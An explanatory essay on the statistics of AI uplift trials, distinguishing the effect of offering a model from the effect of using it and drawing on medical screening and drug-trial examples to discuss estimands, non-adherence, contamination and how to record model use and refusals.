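# The effect of offering an AI model and the effect of using it in uplift trials

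## Access and use in an uplift trial

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use the model, give everyone the same task, and compare the results of people with and without access. AI safety researchers mostly use these trials to study misuse, such as whether a chatbot could bring someone with little training closer to making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Other researchers run the same kind of experiment on programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. The word "uplift" implies a gain, but there may not be one, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

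Developers already test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the best models now beat human experts on biology benchmarks that cover designing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. But benchmarks don't test what matters for misuse, which is whether an untrained person can get the right advice out of a model, recognise it as right, and carry it out by hand.

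It also matters more now for law and company policy. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and several developers have tied their risk thresholds to evaluation results. Researchers can't recruit real attackers for these evaluations, so they recruit students or professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run these studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials with an access arm and a control arm, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants.

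The control arm usually gets the internet without AI, and the access arm gets the same internet plus one or more models. Hong and colleagues used this arrangement in their 2025 laboratory trial. It makes sense to give both arms the internet, since a would-be attacker already has it and the question is what the model adds. Keeping AI out of the control arm is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes control arms limited to "2023 level online resources", a phrase from Anthropic, and notes that search engines now have AI built in and that some of the web is AI-written. Other trials give the control arm human experts or other software. Uplift is measured relative to the control arm, so two trials of the same model can get different results simply because their control arms had different tools.

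The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that leading organisations use it in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and argues that researchers should derive it from an explicit model of the risk and observe how participants work with the system. Kelly and colleagues' own definition of an uplift trial covers the causal effect of "AI access or use". The effects of access and use can differ greatly,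 and the same paper advises researchers to report them separately.

### Assignment, use and outcome

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the difference with a vaccination experiment. Researchers sent a letter to randomly chosen physicians, reminding them of the coming flu season and encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. The researchers wanted to know whether the vaccine kept people out of hospital, but they could only randomise the letter. For each of 2,861 patients, the data show whether the doctor got the letter, whether the patient got the vaccine, and whether the patient later made a flu-related hospital visit.

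An uplift trial has the same three variables. Assignment, Z, is 1 for a participant in the access arm and 0 for one in the control arm. Use, D, is 1 if the participant works with a model. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the participant succeeds at the task. The analyst has to choose and state a definition of use. A participant who types a single question in a month-long study counts as a user under "any use" but not under "heavy use".

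Z and D can differ in either direction. Some people in the access arm may ignore the model because they distrust it, already know the material, or would rather watch a video. Some people in the control arm may use a model anyway, which is called contamination. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that they can use a commercial chatbot after hours. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a clinical trial, where a patient who is denied the drug probably cannot get it.

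The three recorded facts describe a participant under only one assignment, access or control, and nobody can record what the same participant would have done under the other. D(1) denotes whether she would use a model if assigned to access, and D(0) whether she would use one if assigned to control. Y(z, d) denotes how she would do under assignment z and use d. These are potential outcomes, an idea that statisticians trace to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on experiments and to Donald Rubin's later extension of it to data from outside experiments.

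For this person, the effect of using the model when she has access is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), or her result with it minus her result without it. The effect of being offered the model is Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0)), or her result after doing whatever she would do with access minus her result after doing whatever she would do without it. If she would not use the model either way, D(1) and D(0) are both 0, and the offer should not change her result unless it has some effect of its own. It can have one because participants know which arm they are in, and a person who knows she has AI to fall back on may try harder, or less hard, without ever opening it.

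Each effect is the difference between a person's result with treatment and the same person's result without it, but researchers never observe both (Imbens and Angrist, 1994). They have to use other people's results in place of the missing one, and it matters a great deal whose results they use.

### Four types of participant

D(1) and D(0) can each be 0 or 1, so there are four kinds of people. Medical researchers call two of these kinds never-takers and always-takers, but for an AI model, "user" is more natural than "taker".

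| Type | Given access | Denied access | The same person and the flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Uses the model | Does not | Has the jab if the doctor brings it up, otherwise forgets |
| Never-user | Does not | Does not | Hates needles and refuses whoever asks |
| Always-user | Uses the model | Uses one anyway | Books a jab every October without any prompting |
| Defier | Does not | Uses one anyway | Was going to have it, but digs in when a doctor pushes |

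Defiers seem unlikely in an uplift trial, because they would have to avoid the model when it was offered and use it when it was forbidden. Analysts commonly assume that there are none, but *Bayesian Clinical Trial Design for Distributional Outcomes with Noncompliance* stresses that randomisation does not guarantee this. A trial that fully blocks its control arm from using AI has no defiers or always-users, because nobody in that arm can use the model.

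Whether someone is an always-user, a complier or a never-user therefore depends partly on the trial. A student with a chatbot subscription might be an always-user in a study that lets participants go home overnight with the work unfinished, but a complier in one that keeps them in a locked room. The type also depends on how the trial defines use. If the definition changes from any use to heavy use, some compliers become never-users.

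*Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* explains why we usually can't tell which type a given participant is. Someone in the control arm who used no model may be a complier or a never-user, and someone in the access arm who used the model may be a complier or an always-user. To know which, we would have to see what they would have done in the other arm.

### Chance decides access, people decide use

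Analysts treat a participant's type as fixed before random assignment, like her age or her biology grades. Because assignment doesn't depend on any of these, with enough people the two arms end up with about the same mix of skill, motivation and type. Any difference in their results beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the assignment.

Nothing similar holds within an arm, because people can decline what they are offered. R. A. Fisher and Neyman, who founded the theory of randomised experiments, had agriculture in mind, where a plot of land gets whatever fertiliser it is assigned. Imbens describes economists as starting from choice instead of random assignment, since people who take something up were often different before they did so. His example, from a 1951 paper, is a village where everyone may hunt or fish and each person does whichever brings the larger catch. Comparing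 the hunters' catch with the fishers' catch is not much help in predicting what would happen if a randomly chosen villager switched.

In an uplift trial, the participants who use the model most may be the keenest ones, who would have done well without it, or they may be the ones who are struggling.

A Norwegian trial of bowel-cancer screening gives some idea of how large such differences can be. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* (Swanson, Holme and colleagues, 2015) reports its results for people aged 55 to 64. About 65% of those invited to a one-off screening attended. Over the next ten years, 6.7% of those who attended died from any cause, compared with 16.2% of those who were invited but did not attend. Preventing bowel-cancer deaths could explain very little of this 9.5-point gap, because only 0.4% of the control arm, which had no screening, died of bowel cancer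 in those ten years. The people who did not attend were presumably in worse health already.

Comparing the arms as assigned shows a much smaller difference. About 10.0% of the invited group died, including both attenders and non-attenders, against 10.2% of the control arm. Swanson and colleagues estimate the effect of screening at about 0.3 percentage points for people who would attend if invited.

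### Naming the effect

A study that could estimate several effects has to specify exactly which one it aims to estimate. That effect is called the estimand. In 2019, an international guideline for drug trials set out five things to specify when defining an estimand. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists them as the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome measure, the way of summarising the difference, and the handling of events after randomisation, such as a patient stopping the treatment. Three estimands matter most for uplift trials.

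The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of offering access to the model. It is the difference in outcome between the arms as assigned, whether or not participants used the model.

The per-protocol effect is the effect there would have been if everyone had followed the protocol. *Application of the target trial emulation framework to external comparator studies* notes that it equals the intention-to-treat effect when everyone adheres and the treatment does not influence who drops out. A per-protocol analysis, which leaves out the people who broke the protocol, may fail to estimate this effect. In an uplift trial, the per-protocol effect is an effect of use only if the protocol requires participants in the access arm to use the model. If the protocol only permits use, a participant who never opens the model has still followed it, so the per-protocol effect is an effect of access.

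The complier effect is the average effect of using the model among compliers, the people who use it if given access and not otherwise. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, following Imbens and Angrist.

### Sixty users in a hundred

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm. The success rate on the task is 10% without the model and 30% with it. Sixty of the 100 people offered the model use it, and nobody in the control arm uses one.

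| Group | People | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access arm, used the model | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Access arm, did not use it | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Access arm, total | 100 | 22% | 22 |
| Control arm | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The effect of access is 22 minus 10, or 12 percentage points. The effect of use is 30 minus 10, or 20 points. Both figures are correct, and a headline that called either one "the uplift" would leave out information readers need.

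The example ignores luck and assumes that the offer has no effect on the 40 who don't take it up. Its least realistic assumption is that users and non-users would do equally well without the model and would gain equally from using it.

Suppose instead that the 60 users are beginners who would all fail without the model, while the 40 non-users are more experienced and succeed 25% of the time. The control arm, with the same mix of people, still has 10 successes, all from the experienced group. If the model raises the beginners' success rate from 0% to 20%, the access arm has 12 successes among users and 10 among non-users, for a total of 22 again. The effect of access is still 12 percentage points, and the effect on the users is still 20. But anyone who compared users with non-users inside the access arm would find success rates of 20% and 25%, and might well conclude that the model did harm.

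Users and non-users may also have equal starting points but differ in how much they would gain from using the model. Suppose the users go from 10% to 30% as before, but the 40 non-users would have gained nothing even if required to use the model. The complier effect is still 20 points. The per-protocol effect, under a protocol that required everyone in the access arm to use the model, is only 12 points, because 40 people in every 100 would gain nothing. If those 40 would instead have gained 40 points each, the per-protocol effect is 28 points. The trial would record the same 18, 4 and 10 successes in either case, since the 40 never used the model.

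## Which effect answers which decision

Whether the 12-point or the 20-point figure is more useful depends on who needs it and what they can do with it. Medical researchers faced the same problem in NordICC, a large trial of colonoscopy screening for bowel cancer.

### An invitation and a colonoscopy

In *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (2022), Bretthauer, Løberg and colleagues report on a trial of 84,585 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden, aged 55 to 64 at entry. They invited a random third to a single screening colonoscopy, and only 42% of those invited went. After ten years, the risk of bowel cancer was 18% lower in the invited group than in the uninvited group, or one case prevented for every 455 invitations. Bowel cancer killed 0.28% of the invited group and 0.31% of the uninvited group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

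The 18% figure is useful to a health minister who wants to know what the country would gain by sending out the letters. According to *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists*, the trial's purpose was to estimate the benefit of offering colonoscopy to a population. A 58-year-old who has just opened the letter wants to know how going would change her own risk. The per-protocol estimate, which is the effect if everyone invited had turned up, is more useful to her. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, gives it as a 31% lower risk of bowel cancer and a 50% lower risk of dying from it.

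Her figure is less certain than the minister's, because randomisation doesn't make the people who went similar to those who stayed at home. The researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups. The Hospitalist reports that they thought the result was probably still too low, because they could not adjust for every important difference in every country.

The 13-year results show how much the estimated effect of screening depends on the method. The American Gastroenterological Association reports in *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* that the effect of the invitation barely changed, from an 18% reduction to 19%. But the investigators now estimated a bowel-cancer risk of 1.00% if everyone had been screened and 1.80% if nobody had, a reduction of about 44%, up from 31%. Since the effect of the invitation changed so little, three more years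 can hardly explain that increase. The more likely reason is that the investigators used a different method. It doesn't require them to measure every difference between attenders and non-attenders, but it does assume "additive homogeneity", which here means roughly that screening lowers risk by the same number of percentage points in both groups.

### The case for access and the case for use

A developer with a new model is in a similar position to the minister. It can publish the model, hold it back or sell it only to vetted customers, but it can't make anybody use it, or use it well. The developer controls access, so the effect of access is the one that bears on its decision. Plenty of people outside the trial will also ignore the model or give up after a question or two, and an estimate that assumed otherwise wouldn't match what happens there. Access is also what researchers randomise,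 so a simple comparison of the arms gives its effect without any assumption about what sort of person uses AI, provided that few participants drop out.

Defenders of the effect of use reply that the amount of non-use is specific to each trial. Murray, Swanson and Hernán (2019) point out in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* that two trials of the same treatments in the same population can have different intention-to-treat effects, both valid, because participants stuck to their treatment to different degrees. Publishing the result can then change how many people outside the trial take the treatment. News that a chatbot had helped people in a trial could likewise change how many people use it.

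The objection is stronger when the subject is misuse, because the volunteers aren't the people anyone is worried about. According to Paskov and colleagues, the students and professionals who stand in for attackers differ from them systematically in their motivations, incentives and constraints. A student on an hourly wage loses nothing by ignoring the chatbot and watching videos instead. Someone who has spent months planning an attack and is stuck has a strong reason to use it, and to try again the next day if the first answer was useless.

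That may be true of many attackers, but it is a guess about people who don't take part in trials. An attacker may also avoid the model for reasons a volunteer doesn't have, such as fear that the company keeps his questions and will report him, or distrust of advice he can't check. Even a determined person can be bad at using chatbots. Researchers who replace the 60% they observed with an assumed 100% ought to defend that assumption.

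I think a lot turns on why participants didn't use the model.

If participants stopped using the model after a week because its advice was poor, their results belong in the estimate as they stand, because an attacker would get the same poor advice. If they never opened it because they couldn't be bothered or the login page didn't work, it is hard to see why that should reassure anyone. Most trials probably include both kinds of participant. Murray and colleagues recommend that researchers report both the effect of offering and the effect of using, with the methods and conditions behind each. This seems right for uplift trials even when one effect clearly matters more.

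### From a trial to a deployment

A simple formula connects the two effects to the risk from a real release:

risk added = number of attempts × share who use the model × effect among those who use it

In the trial where 60 of every 100 people used the model, the effect among users was 20 percentage points. If 1,000 people attempt the task after release and 60% of them use the model, it adds 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.20, or 120 successes. If 95% of them use it, it adds 190. The effect of access rises from 12 to 19 percentage points, although the model is the same.

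The calculation assumes that using the model has the same effect on the 60% who used it in the trial as on the 95% who would use it outside the trial. The trial can't confirm this, because the 35 extra users in every 100 are the kind of people who didn't use the model when they had it. Access would still add only 12 points if these people gained nothing from using the model, but it would add 26 if they gained 40 points each.

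The same multiplication can be applied to NordICC, where attendance ranged from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway. If a colonoscopy lowers the 13-year risk of bowel cancer by 0.80 percentage points in both countries, an invitation lowers it by about 0.26 points in Poland and 0.49 in Norway. Editorialists quoted by MDedge, a medical news site, suggested that colonoscopy's effectiveness could be closer to the per-protocol result in countries where people accept it more readily.

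The share in the formula should include only people who would otherwise have had no comparable model, since someone who switches from one chatbot to another gains little. The number of attempts may also rise because the model exists. Someone who would never have tried without the model, and who succeeds 30% of the time with it, adds the full 30 points, not just the 20 that the trial measured. An uplift trial can't measure this increase in attempts, because everyone in it attempts the task.

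### Six decisions

A developer that plans to offer a model to the public through its own website, where it can still withdraw the model, needs to estimate the effect of access among the people who will get it. A trial's intention-to-treat effect is a good guide if participants use the model about as much as the public will. If they don't, the formula can adjust the effect for the difference in use.

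The effect also depends on what the control arm can use. If the public already has an equally good model from a rival, one more adds little, and a trial that gave the rival's model to the control arm would show this. A trial that gave the control arm only the internet might show a large effect. Both comparisons are useful, because each release in a series can add almost nothing to the one before while the total risk climbs. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

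Restricting access, for example to vetted laboratories, matters only for compliers, since always-users find a model elsewhere and never-users wouldn't use one anyway. To know how much a restriction would prevent, a regulator therefore needs the complier effect and the share of compliers. Their product is the effect of access, as long as the offer has no effect of its own. The share should be estimated outside the trial, because a study that prevents its control arm from using any model has no always-users and so tends to overstate what a restriction can achieve where people have alternatives.

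Deciding whether to add a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse certain questions, calls for a trial in which one arm gets the model with the safeguard and the other gets it without. The estimand is again an effect of assignment. People who meet a refusal may reword the question, go to another website or give up, and the comparison should include these responses because they determine how well the safeguard works. The safeguard also has to stay the same throughout the study. An expert planning a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse far more often, apparently after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

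Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines, cannot be undone. Copies spread, and people who have them can remove the model's refusals and keep getting better at using it for years. The number of volunteers who didn't use the model during one trial therefore has little bearing on whether to release it. The developer needs to know the effect of using the model competently without its safeguards, compared with what people can do using the open models they already have. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that most people who want to misuse the model will use it.

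To rule out that a model would help a determined attacker, a developer needs to know the effect of sustained use on people with the attacker's likely background. The complier effect may cover only people with a different background. For example, if beginners use the model and experienced biologists ignore it, as in one version of the earlier example, the complier effect is an effect on beginners, but the attacker may be a biologist. The per-protocol effect covers both groups if the protocol requires serious use, but researchers can estimate it well only if they get most participants to use the model.

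Ruling out an effect above a given size also depends more on the top of the confidence interval than on the estimate. With 100 people in each arm and success rates of 22% and 10%, the 95% interval for the effect of access runs from about 2 to 22 points. Dividing the upper end by the 60% who used the model gives about 37 points for the effect of use. If a developer had promised to stay below 25 points, the upper end for access would be within that limit, but the upper end for use would exceed it.

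Even a convincing result would cover only the task in the trial. Researchers have to narrow an attack to one route before studying it, and Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. They add that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, which an average can hide.

The last decision concerns the future, when people will be more skilled with AI. The same expert complained that people often conflate "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" with how well they would do with the same model if they got much better at using AI in the few years after its launch. The second question is often the one people want answered for safety purposes. A trial with today's volunteers can answer the first question, but neither its effect of access nor its effect of use answers the second, because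 even the volunteers who used the model did so with today's skill.

Skill can change both the share of people who use the model and how much it helps them. If use rose from 60% to 95% and the effect among users from 20 to 30 points, access would add 28.5 points instead of 12. There is little evidence on how large such changes would be. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another said repeating a study with the same group six months later would give a different result because people would know language models better.

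These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and, in July and August 2025, interviewed the 16 who agreed. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. But the distinction doesn't depend on how many experts endorse it. Researchers can get closer to the effect that future users will experience by recruiting people who already use AI well or by training participants before the task. They then have to report that they did this, because a trial of such participants is a poor guide to what untrained people can do today. Paskov and colleagues also suggest combining uplift estimates with forecasting and scenario analysis when the question is changing faster than any single study can answer it.

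### Is intention-to-treat conservative?

Many researchers favour the intention-to-treat effect because they regard it as conservative. Participants who don't take the treatment pull the difference between the arms towards zero, so if the trial still shows a difference, the effect of the treatment itself is probably at least that large. This caution is sensible when a company wants to show that its drug works, because the error counts against the company's claim.

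In a trial of harm, the same error favours the company. Hernán and Hernández-Díaz (2011), in *Beyond the intention to treat in comparative effectiveness research*, argue that intention-to-treat analysis is not conservative in safety trials. Murray and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Women's Health Initiative, which randomly assigned postmenopausal women to hormone therapy or a placebo. The rate of breast cancer was 25% higher among women assigned to hormones than among those assigned to the placebo. But after six years, only 58% of the hormone arm and 62% of the placebo arm were still taking their assigned pills. Researchers estimated that if everyone had followed the protocol, the rate would have been 68% higher with hormones than with the placebo. A woman who intended to take the pills every day would have needed to know the second figure.

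A misuse trial tests for harm, so a model passes if its effect is below the developer's limit. If that limit is 15 points, the model in the example passes on the effect of offering it (12 points) but fails on the effect of using it (20 points). If fewer people had opened the model, the effect of offering it would have been even further below the limit.

Statisticians know this problem best from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The review *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* describes drug-safety trials of the same form, which set out to show that a new drug causes no more harm than a placebo. A developer does much the same when it tries to show that its model adds less than some number of percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. In such tests, anything that makes the arms'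 results more alike makes the claim easier to support.

Even a small amount of non-adherence can distort a trial's result. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, consider trials of a treatment that is worse by the full non-inferiority margin. Such a trial should wrongly declare the treatment acceptable 2.5% of the time, but if 10% of participants switch to the other arm's treatment, an intention-to-treat analysis can do so 8% to 10% of the time. In an uplift trial, the equivalent is a few people in the access arm ignoring the model and a few in the control arm using one on their phones.

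Restricting the analysis to people who followed the rules isn't a safe remedy. Mo and colleagues discuss an arthritis trial that compared continuous medication with reducing the dose when the disease allowed. In the dose-reduction arm, 37% of patients stayed on continuous treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. Leaving them out makes that arm look healthier than it was, while including them makes the two arms' treatments more alike. Both analyses may therefore have favoured the claim that reducing the dose was no worse.

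Intention-to-treat analysis is sometimes more cautious than per-protocol analysis. *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis* examined 164 comparisons from antibiotic non-inferiority trials and found that the intention-to-treat estimate was the more cautious one in about half of them (83). This doesn't show that intention-to-treat is safe, because the review compared the two analyses only with each other, and both can be wrong about the effect of the drug.

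Murray and colleagues note that the intention-to-treat effect can even exceed the effect of use, because it includes any effect of the assignment itself. They also warn about trials that compare two active treatments which people take up at different rates. Suppose an old model and a new one each add 20 points for anyone who uses them, but 90% of one arm use the new model and only 50% of the other use the old one. The new model would appear to add 8 points more, only because more people used it. That may be useful to a developer choosing between two releases, but it doesn't show that the new model helps its users more.

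### Five ways to treat an event after randomisation

Researchers need to write down their chosen effect precisely enough that nobody can reinterpret it after seeing the results. *Applying the estimands framework to non-inferiority trials* (Morgan, White and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to participants who don't follow their treatment. The framework comes from ICH E9(R1), the 2019 drug-trial guideline that lists the five parts of an estimand. The FDA published the American edition as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

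The guideline calls something an "intercurrent event" if it happens after treatment starts and affects what the outcome means or whether there is one. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, add another one, or die. Similarly, a participant in an eight-week uplift trial might stop using the model in week two, turn to videos, and complete the task in week seven. The guideline offers five strategies for dealing with such events.

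| Strategy | What it does with the event | The participant who stopped in week two |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome whether or not the event happened | Counts as a success in the access arm |
| Hypothetical | Asks what the outcome would have been without the event | Gets an estimate of how she would have done had she kept using the model |
| Principal stratum | Looks only at people who would, or would not, have the event | Falls outside a comparison of people who would keep using the model if given access |
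| While on treatment | Uses the outcome up to the event | Contributes the steps she had completed by week two |
| Composite | Makes the event part of the outcome | Counts as a failure, if success means finishing while still using the model |

The treatment policy strategy, applied to non-use, gives the intention-to-treat effect. The per-protocol effect is hypothetical, and compliers are a principal stratum.

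The composite strategy looks perverse in this example, since a person who completes a dangerous task is dangerous whether or not she is still using the chatbot. It makes more sense if the developer's monitoring would have suspended a participant's account and alerted the police. Researchers could then count her as having failed, because a real attack might well have ended there. The guideline allows different strategies for different events in the same trial.

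The while-on-treatment strategy suits a drug that relieves symptoms until a patient dies of something else, but it fits an uplift trial less well. People who find the model useless will tend to stop using it early, so their results cover a shorter period, and the control arm has no matching point at which to stop measuring. Researchers could still use the strategy for a narrow question, such as how many steps people complete in their first week with a model.

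With a principal stratum, people who would keep using the model if given access can be confused with people who were seen to keep using it. The first group exists in both arms, but its members can't be identified in the control arm. Comparing persistent users in the access arm with the whole control arm mixes the effect of the model with the effect of being persistent. The guideline also recommends reporting the size of the stratum, if known. Size matters because a complier effect of 20 points could apply to 60% of participants or to only 5%.

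Most arguments about attackers rely on the hypothetical strategy, and the guideline advises caution about it. "If she had kept using the model" could mean that someone paid the volunteer to continue, that she was more determined, or that the model gave her better advice, and each would lead to a different result. Researchers have to say which they mean. They should also be able to explain why the event would go differently in practice than it did in the trial. An attacker's greater determination is a reasonable explanation if the volunteer stopped because she was bored, but a weak one if she stopped because the model kept giving her bad advice. The guideline similarly notes that a patient's inability to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that the drug can't do her much good.

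Under the guideline, researchers start from the question and then look for a design and an analysis that can answer it. Sometimes they will find no reliable way to estimate the effect they care about most. In that case, the guideline suggests that a treatment policy estimate may be more generally acceptable for showing a drug's benefits, and recommends presenting the more relevant estimate beside it with its limitations. For a misuse trial, presenting the more relevant estimate is the more important part of this advice, because a treatment policy estimate alone can make a model look safer than it is. Whichever estimate they emphasize, researchers need a record of who stopped using the model, when, and preferably why.

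## Recording and reporting who used the model and how much

It is harder to establish whether someone has used a chatbot than whether they have had a colonoscopy, which a hospital records. A report that "60% used the model" is unclear unless the researchers explain what they counted as use. Readers need that percentage to estimate the effect of use from the effect of access.

### What to count

| Measure | What it misses |
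|---|---|
| At least one message | Treats someone who typed "hello" like someone who relied on the model for weeks |
| Messages per session | One careful message can do the work of thirty short ones, and confused people send more |
| Tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text | Pasted documents and long-winded answers raise the count whether or not anyone reads them |
| Active time | People leave windows open, and they go on using an answer after they have copied it into a notebook |
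| Use on the step that decided the outcome | Needs a timed record of the task as well as the chat |
| Advice followed | Needs someone to compare the chat with what the participant did, and she might have done the same anyway |

Software can record messages, tokens and time with almost no effort. Kelly and colleagues, who drew up 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, recommend logging the number of queries, active and idle time, and how often people revise their work. These counts are useful for identifying people who ignored the model, but much less useful for judging whether it helped anyone.

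Suppose a task has five steps and most people fail at the third. A participant who uses the model heavily on the first two steps but turns to a video for the third will have a high message count, even though she got no AI help where she needed it. Researchers often don't know which step will be hardest until the trial is over. They can use a pilot to choose a step beforehand, or record use separately for every step.

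None of these counts measures how well a person uses the model. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that results depend on how people write their prompts, interpret the answers and combine the model with other tools. Raters who don't know the outcomes could score this skill from the chats by checking whether the participant described what had gone wrong, asked a follow-up question, or caught a mistake. The score should stay separate from the amount of use, because more reminders might change the result if people barely opened the model, but training would probably do more if they worked with it for weeks and got little out of it.

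Only participants in the access arm have chats with the study's model, so researchers can't score the control arm from chats. But they can measure everyone's skill with AI before the trial starts, and Kelly and colleagues recommend recording prior AI use and AI literacy before randomisation.

### Attendance, adherence and use

Many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist that medical researchers use to report randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. One of the new items covers what participants actually received, as opposed to what the protocol planned. The EQUATOR Network's *24a. Intervention and comparator as administered* explains this item and gives two examples that show how much the choice of measure matters.

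In a trial of exercise therapy, 96% of the 174 people assigned to exercise alone completed the first session and 93% completed the second, but only 79% completed the treatment. In a heart trial, one arm was supposed to take aspirin and a second anti-clotting drug for three months, then the second drug alone. After a year, 95.0% of that arm were still taking the second drug, but adherence to the protocol was 79.3%, partly because some patients kept taking aspirin after the three months.

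In an uplift trial, adherence is likely to be higher than use, because participants who ignore the model are still following a protocol that permits its use but doesn't require it. A trial could have perfect attendance and 95% adherence even if a third of the access arm hardly used the model. Reports therefore need separate figures for attendance, adherence and use.

Researchers can raise use with reminders, training or payment, but then they have to report doing so. The EQUATOR Network warns that intensive efforts to maximise adherence can inflate estimates of benefit, which then can't be reproduced under ordinary conditions. Researchers running a misuse trial may still want to maximise use, since a determined attacker would use the model without reminders. But the result would mislead a reader who took it for the effect of just publishing the model.

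### When the model refuses

A participant who asks the model for help and gets a refusal has used it by any count of messages but received no help. The clearest way to record this is as "use without help".

Moving her to the non-users would change the estimand. If she counts as a user, the analysis estimates the effect of working with the model as it is, refusals included. If only people who got answers count as users, it estimates the effect of getting answers. That effect will usually be larger, and it is more relevant to an attacker who has found a way round the safeguards. Both are reasonable to estimate, but a reader can tell them apart only if the report gives how many people tried and how many got an answer.

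Some refusals are hard to spot. The model may answer a narrower question than the one asked, or leave out the detail that mattered, and a beginner may never notice. Someone who knows the subject has to read at least a sample of the chats.

Researchers should log the model's version with each message, because refusals can start partway through a study, as the cybersecurity team mentioned earlier found. Paskov and colleagues point out that if an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between arms can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing model. If the update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm get different treatments.

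### Finding AI use in the control arm

Researchers can make it hard for the control arm to use AI, watch for AI use, or ask about it afterwards, but each method misses some people who used it.

The practitioners in the interviews suggested blocking AI websites on the study's network and giving participants restricted Chromebooks. Blocking sites on the laboratory's wifi doesn't stop participants from using a phone on mobile data or a computer at home. Recording blocked attempts is still useful, because someone who tried to open a chatbot ten times in the laboratory may well have opened one that evening. Kelly and colleagues add browser extensions, activity logs and screen recordings, which cover only the devices set up for them. The 2025 laboratory trial kept chat logs and records of internet searches.

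An exit survey can capture AI use on phones and in the evenings, but only if participants answer honestly. Kelly and colleagues note that participants may underreport AI use because they fear looking dependent on it, and those in the control arm would also be admitting to breaking the rules. Some practitioners therefore favour an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This can only work if participants believe they won't be penalised, so they should hear about it from someone who doesn't decide their pay.

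Paskov and colleagues observe that paying a bonus for success imitates a real attacker's motivation but also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat.

Practitioners also suggested removing participants who broke the rules, or excluding the data of those who admitted it. This is risky because control participants who secretly use a chatbot may be the keenest to succeed, and equally keen participants would remain in the access arm. Removing them from the control arm alone would then make that arm look worse and exaggerate the effect of access. It is safer to keep them in their assigned arm and record that they used AI. Researchers can exclude them in an additional analysis.

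Undetected contamination can cause an equally large error in the other direction, making the estimated effect of use too low. In the trial with 100 people per arm, the estimate was 20 points (12 divided by 0.60), which assumes that nobody in the control arm used AI. If 20% of the control arm secretly used an equally good model, the difference in use was only 40 percentage points and the estimate should have been 30 points (12 divided by 0.40). Failing to record use in the access arm, for example because participants used their own chatbot subscriptions instead, makes the estimate too high.

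AI advice can also reach people who never open a model. A participant in the access arm may explain the model's answer to a friend in the control arm. Logs won't record this, so researchers should ask about it in the exit survey.

### AI summaries in search results

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links. Blocking chatbot sites on the network doesn't remove these summaries, because they come from the search engine itself. So a control participant can get an answer from a language model without intending to use AI or knowing that she has.

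Whether this is contamination depends on what the researchers are comparing. If they want to know what a new model adds to today's internet, the summaries belong in the control arm. To compare AI with no AI, they have to remove the summaries or find a search engine without them. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that any control arm will have some technology, including tools that people no longer call AI.

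The summaries also make it harder to define use. If use means reading anything that a language model wrote, nearly everybody in both arms may count as a user, and the difference in use between the arms will be close to zero. Dividing the effect of offering the model by that difference would give a huge and meaningless number. A better definition covers the study's models and comparable chatbots, while the study separately records how often each arm saw search summaries. Search engines that let people ask follow-up questions are still hard to classify, because they work much like chatbots.

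### Fixing the definition before the results

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in the access arm sent the model at least one message, and 40 of them used it on most days. If access added 12 points and nobody in the control arm used AI, the estimated effect of use is 20 points when a single message counts as use, and 30 when only use on most days counts. A developer that had promised to stay below 25 points could pass or fail by changing the definition. The stricter definition also gives too high a figure if the 20 light users gained anything from the model. But the main problem is that a team that has seen both numbers will find it very hard to choose between them impartially.

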